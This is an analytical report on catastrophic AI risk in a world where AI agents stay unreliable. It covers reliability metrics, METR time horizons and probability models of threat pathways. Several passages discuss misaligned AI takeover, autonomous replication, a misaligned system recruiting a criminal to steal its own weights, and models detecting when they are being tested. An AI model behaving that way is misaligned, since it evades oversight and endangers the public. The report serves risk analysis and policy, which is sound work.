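# Which catastrophic AI risks remain if AI agents stay unreliable

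## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk ask how artificial intelligence could contribute to mass deaths, the lasting failure of vital services, or an irreversible loss of political control. The answer depends on what AI systems can do, and their abilities have grown unevenly. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, at first withheld from the public, can find software flaws that no human had found. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that general access to the model would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and web browser. Yet when Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research engineer or scientist. The survey result comes from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, as excerpted in the online post *Excerpts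 and notes on Mythos model card*. It suggests that few of the people who knew the model well would have trusted it to do a week of open-ended research unsupervised.

Suppose AI systems stayed superhuman at some narrow tasks while agents kept failing often at long, unsupervised work. Which routes to catastrophe would stay open in such an unreliable-agent world, and which would close? Would the main danger come from people who misuse AI, from AI systems that pursue aims nobody wanted, or from plain error? Agents in December 2026 only partly fit this premise, because failures on long tasks have become rarer but still happen. Anthropic, for example, reports that its later model Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

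### Agents and reliability

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human input between steps. It may open files, run programs or send messages. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may delete a file before anyone notices the mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that agents carry heightened risks because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

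Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent succeeds, as distinct from whether it can succeed at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores each of these qualities from 0 to 1. To measure consistency, the evaluator runs every task several times and records the share of runs that succeed, p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves every task on half of its runs scores 0, even though both have an average success rate of 50%.

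The robustness score is an agent's accuracy when something goes wrong, such as a tool failing, divided by its accuracy under normal conditions. A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. For predictability, the evaluator pairs each success with each failure and counts how often the agent had expressed more confidence in the success. If the score is high, the user can rely on the agent's confidence to decide which results to check before acting on them.

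The same paper counts safety as a fourth part of reliability, measured by how often and how badly an agent breaks rules such as a ban on destructive operations. Safety is better kept separate here, because the question is whether unreliable agents cause grave harm. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of low danger.

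An agent's time horizon combines ability and reliability in a single figure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. For the best software agents of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of just over two hours at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%.

### Jagged capability

Researchers call an AI system's abilities jagged when it does well at some difficult tasks and badly at others that look no harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence next to "holes" of error, where a small change in wording can move the system from one to the other. Such a system can be very good on average and still hard to use, because the user cannot tell where the holes are. The paper draws on a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work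 on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the phrase "jagged intelligence" is credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

That last paper also gives a partial explanation, from a small, artificial case. The experimenters trained a neural network on a task that depended on five sums over a board of records, then looked for those sums inside it. The network had learned them unevenly, which accounted for some of its wrong answers. Some failures remained even with exact sums. The same inspection is far harder in a large commercial model, because nobody knows which intermediate quantities a task requires.

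An unreliable agent has an ability but does not always use it, or does not notice that it should. This differs from a weak model, which lacks the ability altogether and does not succeed with further attempts. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that kept failing at a chess endgame problem, though it could have used its coding skill and a chess library it had already loaded to check whether its proposed positions were valid. The paper attributes this to missing metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking and change course.

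A person can often make up for an agent's unreliability when a task is checkable, meaning that someone can test the result quickly and easily. The person can run the agent many times and keep a successful result, as long as the agent sometimes succeeds. This is harder on long projects with few checks along the way, and an older comparison of agents with human experts fits that pattern. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, the top agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the agents two to one when both had 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes these figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Agents have improved since, but the results show that a system can beat experts at short work and lose to them at long work in the same field.

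### Four causes of harm

In this report, catastrophe means mass deaths, the lasting failure of vital services, or an irreversible loss of political control. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term "severe harm" without setting a precise threshold. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, since such crashes happen regularly with human drivers, while the permanent destruction of humanity falls above it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) distinguish catastrophes in general from existential ones, from which humanity could not recover. They count a permanent dystopia as existential.

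The DeepMind plan classifies the causes of harm largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims or means that its developer and user did not want. Shah and colleagues write that such a system "knowingly" causes harm, but they use the word broadly. It applies whenever the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could never state that reason.

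An accident, or mistake, is harm caused by an AI system's error when neither the person nor the system intends harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. A gradual handover of political and economic decisions to AI would be an example.

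Hendrycks and colleagues had used a similar scheme two years earlier, but they traced accidents to the organisations that build and run AI, as in the Chernobyl and Challenger space shuttle disasters. They included the leak or theft of a dangerous model from a careless laboratory. Bengio and colleagues use three groups instead of four. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Source of the harm | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
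|---|---|---|---|
| A person who intends it | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| An AI system with unwanted aims | Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Error without a harmful aim | Mistakes | Organizational risks | Malfunctions (reliability challenges) |
| The interplay of many actors | Structural risks | AI race | Systemic risks |

"Malfunctions" is too broad a category if agents stay unreliable. Frequent failures should make accidents more common wherever people give agents authority, but they should also make a misaligned agent worse at carrying out a long plan against its overseers. The DeepMind scheme separates these effects, though it needs two corrections.

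Shah and colleagues limit misuse to harm against the developer's intent. That leaves out a company or government that uses its own AI to seize power, so the wider definition above is better. As for accidents, they expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because defences against deliberate attackers also stop errors and because safety engineering already works well. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology. But they are writing about AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and one of their main remedies for mistakes is more capable AI. If agents stay unreliable, much of that remedy is unavailable. The remaining remedies are to keep AI out of the most dangerous settings, verify its actions before they take effect, and introduce it in stages.

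The categories in all of these schemes overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. Reducing one risk can also increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many techniques for making AI follow its developer's aims plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

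### Seven threat pathways

Analysts use threat pathways to explain how a cause of harm would lead to the harm. A threat pathway is the sequence of steps by which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues describe these pathways by asking what an AI system can do, who would use it, what they would do with it and how much damage would follow. Seven pathways cover the main concerns, and the work an AI would have to do differs greatly between them.

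- Vulnerability discovery. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, and an exploit is a program that uses it. The AI would search through code for such flaws. The searcher can often test a suspected flaw quickly, so failed attempts cost little.
- Biological assistance. The AI would act as adviser and troubleshooter to people who want to make a biological weapon. They would still do the physical work, and a novice among them might not recognise bad advice.
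- Persuasion. The AI would write messages or hold conversations with large numbers of people, toward an aim that a person had chosen. Each exchange is short, and many can fail without ending the campaign.
- Autonomous replication. An AI system would copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there without human help. It would have to obtain computing power, get past identity checks and survive attempts to shut it down, all in one connected effort.
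- Takeover. AI systems would gain lasting control over people or institutions against their will. Bengio and colleagues expect this to require deception, evasion of oversight and long-range planning in combination, over extended periods and in the face of human countermeasures.
- Seizure of power by people. A leader or small group would use AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and for tasks that once needed many willing helpers. Staff can correct errors in much of this bulk work. Replacing soldiers or officials outright would call for far more dependable systems.
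- Accidents in vital systems. An agent with authority over electricity, finance or weapons would make an error that people could not contain in time. This takes no special ability, only someone's decision to trust the agent with control.

When people direct the AI, the risk depends partly on uplift, which is how much better they do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. The risk also depends on access, because anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it after release.

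### A conditional question and its evidence

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed the closest published description of a world in which AI has superhuman narrow abilities but agents never become reliable. Bengio and colleagues reproduce this scenario, called "progress stalls". In it, AI systems of 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they lose coherence over longer ones and rely on humans for detailed prompts, review and context. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Agents have kept improving in 2026, so the scenario is more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

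Assuming that AI agents stay unreliable separates the dangers that require better agents from those that don't. This distinction matters for what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. If AI-assisted hacking requires only a narrowly skilled AI and a person directing it, defences against it are needed before agents become reliable.

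No single kind of evidence is enough to answer the question. A calculation can show how small error rates add up over a long task, but it is only as accurate as its assumptions. Measurements show what agents did on a fixed set of tasks, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better in tests than in practical use. A failed test also does not prove that a system lacks an ability, because a different prompt may bring it out and some models can detect when they are being tested.

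Controlled trials can compare people who have AI with people who do not, but law and ethics keep researchers from testing actual weapons development. Observed attacks and accidents show what has happened outside the laboratory, but victims often don't report them, and small incidents are a poor guide to an event that has never occurred. Assessments of the most extreme outcomes therefore rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities.

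## Calculation: why unreliability blocks some threats and not others

An agent that often fails can be useless for one harmful project and good enough for another. Elementary probability explains much of the difference. A calculation with abstract steps and invented success rates can show which features of a threat matter when agents are unreliable, but not how large any real danger is.

### Chains and repeated tries

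Suppose a project has n steps and all of them have to succeed. If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the project with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 500-step project about 0.7% of the time.

When a single success is enough, an unreliable agent can still be likely to succeed if it can try many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

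Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent with a 90% success rate, ten tries give a pass@k of almost 100% and a pass^k of about 35%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found across 15 models that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, so their pass^k stays below their pass@k. A high pass@k is enough for someone who needs one working break-in, but an agent in charge of a power grid needs a high pass^k.

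Some large projects consist of many short, separate tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same goes for a search through ten million words of text, which many agents could share. Debugging a complex system is different, because each fix may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. An agent that loses track after an hour could therefore help with a huge search but not with a long debugging job.

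### Checks, detection and human help

Checking and retrying each step can make an unreliable agent much more likely to finish a long project. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes a 50-step project about 0.5% of the time. If it gets up to three tries at each step, and a perfect checker rejects every wrong result, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand times. The agent then completes the project about 95% of the time.

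Checking each step greatly reduces the work needed to succeed. If only the finished project can be tested, the same agent needs about 580 complete runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If every step can be checked, it needs about 55 single-step attempts on average to finish the project. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the related formal point that more samples make a useful action more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, and that a check on completed outputs does not necessarily provide the information that a check on each step does.

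Repeated tries also help less when defenders can detect failures. Suppose defenders catch each failed attempt with probability d, and catching one ends the effort. An attempt can succeed (probability p), fail and alert the defenders (probability (1 − p)d), or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before detection is therefore p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p at 2% and d at 5%, this chance is 29%, whereas without detection the attacker would eventually succeed. The effort lasts about 14 attempts on average.

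If the agent succeeded on half of its attempts, the same defenders would stop it only about 5% of the time. Detection works best against unreliable agents because they produce more failures for defenders to notice.

The formula covers only a single effort, however. If ten people try separately, each with a 29% chance, and catching one does not stop the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. A misaligned system might not get further tries, because its developer could withdraw every copy after discovering one attempt.

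A person can also take over the steps that an agent does badly. Suppose an agent working on a 50-step project has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 45 steps but only a 50% chance on each of the other five. Alone, it finishes the project about 3% of the time. If a person does those five steps with a 95% chance of success on each, the figure rises to 74%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the harmless example of AI coding assistants, which programmers adopted widely despite their errors because a human reviews the code before it takes effect.

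### Failures that come together

All of these figures are correct only if failures are independent, which they are not. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, the agent would solve 99.9% of them within ten tries. But if a third of the tasks are beyond its ability, it will never solve more than about two-thirds, however many times it tries.

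Other data show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines repeated runs by 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The observed figure was 83%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how much retries help when problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Its measured success rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. Adding a second model had limited benefit because it tended to fail on the same problems.

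A string of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible, though. METR normally launches six runs per task, and an agent with a 2% success rate would fail all six about 89% of the time but would probably succeed at least once in 200 tries. The cap also matters less to a person who would be satisfied with any one of many targets and can abandon the hopeless ones. An agent in the middle of a chain can't switch targets this way, because it has to complete the specific step it is on.

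### Checkers that make mistakes

Some checkers are nearly perfect, such as a proof checker, which is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Most others accept some wrong results. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and a share f of wrong ones. If the searcher stops at the first accepted result, the chance that it is correct is at most p / (p + (1 − p)f), however many tries the searcher allows. With p at 2% and f at 5%, this ceiling is 29%. It is a simple case of a ceiling that Iyengar derives. The formula is also the detection formula with f in place of d, since a false acceptance ends the search just as detection does.

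Small checking errors also accumulate over a chain of steps. In the 50-step example with three tries per step, a checker that wrongly accepts one bad result in ten would lower the chance of finishing from 95% to 55%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much retrying can help on short programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a limited set of tests, then applied a much fuller set. The weaker models more often produced code that passed the first set and failed the second. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited retries. When the researchers also penalized wrong code that passed the first set, the best number of tries was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, so an answer that passes after many attempts is more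 likely to be wrong.

Even when one of many attempts is correct, it can be hard to identify. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the chance of at least one sample being correct rose above 95%, but three common methods of picking it out stopped improving at around 100 samples. Adding more AI judges is not enough either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

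These results weaken the case for retries in fields where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, but they matter much less where a result visibly works or fails.

### The half-life model and its critics

The chain formula requires a number of steps, but real tasks rarely have a definite number. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a human would need to complete it. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so h is a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

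Under the model, higher reliability also requires much shorter tasks. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so it should manage 99% reliability only on tasks of under a minute. Ord thought the model's good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

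Two observations fit the half-life model poorly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study behind Ord's data, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times. Humans also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of those.

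Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, the shape, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. The shape was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. With a shape of 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to what METR found.

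This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. For a task ten times as long as that horizon, the half-life model gives a success rate of 0.1%, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who could repeat the whole task 50 times without consequences would have roughly a 95% chance of at least one success. The change also shrinks the 99% horizon from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. However, the Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's own curve, and the two differ about twentyfold on the 99% horizon. Ord calls such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

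As Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper, a further problem is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. If two kinds of task are equally common, an agent might have a 90% chance of avoiding failure in each hour of human work on one kind and a 10% chance on the other. Its average success rate would then be 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, although a constant failure rate would seem to predict 25% on two-hour tasks. The risk of failure appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within each kind of task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and the remaining ones are mostly easy.

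*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs to do so instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during the task, the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower, because the agent has to get through the risky opening twice rather than once.

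Zhao found no model for which METR's data clearly showed a falling rate. For the five leading models in the older of two datasets, the evidence was against a falling rate. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that long tasks contain the same mixture of hard and easy work as short ones, which nobody can confirm from these data. Even a clear result would not show whether errors build up during a task or whether longer tasks are harder for agents in a way that human time does not capture.

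The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how many steps it has. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the constant-rate idea to mathematical programming problems, and warns that solving many of them depends more on one correct insight than on a long derivation without errors.

Success falls with task length on all of these curves, so the dispute does not undermine the chain argument's claim that longer pathways are harder to complete. How quickly success falls is uncertain, and an agent can find a few long tasks easy even when its average success at that length is low. It is therefore safer to call a long pathway difficult for unreliable agents than impossible.

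### Four questions to ask of any pathway

The calculations lead to four questions.

1. How long is the unbroken chain? The relevant length is the number of steps that have to succeed in a row, with no chance to check and redo them. The total amount of work can be much larger.
2. Can someone check the results? Frequent, accurate checks turn a long chain into many short tasks. They also affect which skills AI systems acquire, because developers can most easily train a model by trial and error where a computer can score the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested recent models for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.
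3. Are failures cheap and unseen? If so, a low success rate is only an expense. If failures alert defenders or use up scarce materials, the number of tries is limited.
4. Can a person do the weak steps? A skilled partner can replace the agent where it fails and catch its mistakes elsewhere. A novice may do neither.

The first three questions assume that a person or system is trying to cause harm. In an accident, the failure itself causes the damage, so unreliability raises the risk. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions without review and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The formula is the same as for the attacker with 200 tries, but here each action is another chance for something to go wrong. For comparison, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic error per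 billion flight hours.

This risk exists only where agents have authority, so frequent small failures may reduce it by making operators cautious enough to review more actions or keep agents away from vital systems. Rare but severe failures are more dangerous in this respect, because an operator may see months of good performance before the first one.

Applied to the seven pathways, the four questions give the following predictions for a world in which agents stay unreliable.

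| Pathway | Unbroken chain | Can someone check results? | Are failures cheap and unseen? | Can a person do the weak steps? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Short | Often, by testing | Mostly, during the search | Yes, with some skill | Open |
| Biological assistance | Short for advice, long for the physical work | Experts can; novices often cannot | Cheap for advice, costly in the laboratory | Yes, but only with training | Partly open, mainly to skilled people |
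| Persuasion | Short | Partly; changes of mind are hard to measure | Mostly | Yes | Open, if AI messages have a real effect |
| Autonomous replication | Long | In part | Not if computer providers are watching | Only if someone helps | Mostly closed |
| Takeover | Very long | Rarely | No | Only with human accomplices | Mostly closed |
| Seizure of power by people | Short for surveillance and propaganda, long for replacing officials | In part | Often, for a group already in power | Yes, with loyal staff | Partly open |
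| Accidents in vital systems | None needed; one error may be enough | Perhaps too late | No; the failure is the harm | Yes, if people review actions in time | More likely wherever agents have authority |

Several entries in the table depend on what counts as part of a pathway. An attacker can search for a software flaw in private, but when they use it against a defended organisation, every failed attempt could be detected. Biological assistance divides similarly into advice and physical work. Autonomous replication would be more feasible than the table suggests if a system could make many separate attempts without providers noticing, because it would then resemble a series of retries more than a single chain.

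The two "mostly closed" predictions are also the most sensitive to progress. In the 500-step example, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of finishing from 0.7% to 61%, and raising it to 99.99% increases the chance to 95%. Someone who tracked only whether whole projects succeeded would see almost all of them fail until the error rate was close to the level at which most succeed.

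## How reliable agents are now, and how fast that is changing

The predictions so far assume that agents often fail at long, unsupervised work. In late 2026, this is true of some kinds of work but not others. Agents can finish many software tasks that would take an expert a full day, but they still fall short on work whose results nobody can check quickly.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

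*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by researchers at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

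Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. From these runs they computed twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score averages the first three categories and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

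The consistency score described earlier is strict. An agent that fails a task on one run in five scores only 0.36 on it. Calibration, one of the predictability metrics, measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent claims 90% confidence on a set of tasks and succeeds on 70% of them, the gap is 0.2, so it scores 0.8. Users can't rely on good calibration alone to decide which results to check. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures. Discrimination, also described earlier, measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

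Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

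Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how consistency is scored, because an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. If its successor solves the task on half of its runs, accuracy rises from 0 to 50% while consistency falls from 1 to 0. Training probably matters too. The paper finds little progress on consistency and discrimination, but calibration and safety improved, and it suggests that developers deliberately worked on those two. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

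The test used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) per benchmark, and it included only 26 airline tasks. It also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models of late 2026. It is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency, but weaker evidence about how often the newest agents fail.

### What a time horizon measures

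METR tracks agents' progress on longer tasks by computing time horizons. It first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

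log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs to do the task. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. Its odds are one to one at eight hours, two to one at four hours and four to one at two hours. Four to one is an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is two hours. At 32 hours the odds are one to four, a 20% chance.

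The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well would need less time.

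The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

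Because the curve averages over tasks, even an 80% horizon does not show whether an agent always fails the same fifth of the tasks or fails each task one time in five. This is one reason horizons can grow quickly while the Princeton consistency scores barely change.

In early 2026, METR's test suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from that time, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone who could discard the failed attempts could have used the model on most of these tasks, but someone who needed it to succeed the first time could have relied on it for only about a fifth.

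### How fast horizons are growing

The time horizon of the best agents has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and eightfold if it doubles every four months.

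Forecasters have underestimated recent progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

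By then the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

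Two statistical critiques from the autumn of 2026 question what the horizons mean more than whether they are growing. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

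This matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in or near the flat region. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relationship should stay steady beyond the longest tasks now available, which are about 30 hours long. There could be another flat stretch, which agents would cross quickly, or a steep one, where they would appear to stall.

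The other critique concerns METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR's method treats each figure as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer ErnestScribbler, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

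An error of that size would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about five to 28 hours. At one doubling every four months, an agent's horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in about five months, so the uncertainty could shift the date at which agents reach a given level by a few months without changing the overall trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that might affect the doubling time itself. If METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

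### Work that nobody can quickly check

Much of the speed-up comes from tasks that a computer can score. Developers can train models on these tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with results that are harder to verify.

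The November update included some of those tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded and, according to Newsroom America, did not consider useful in any case. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Still, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the best designs a year earlier were clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton paper, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

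Employers who try agents on their own work see a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

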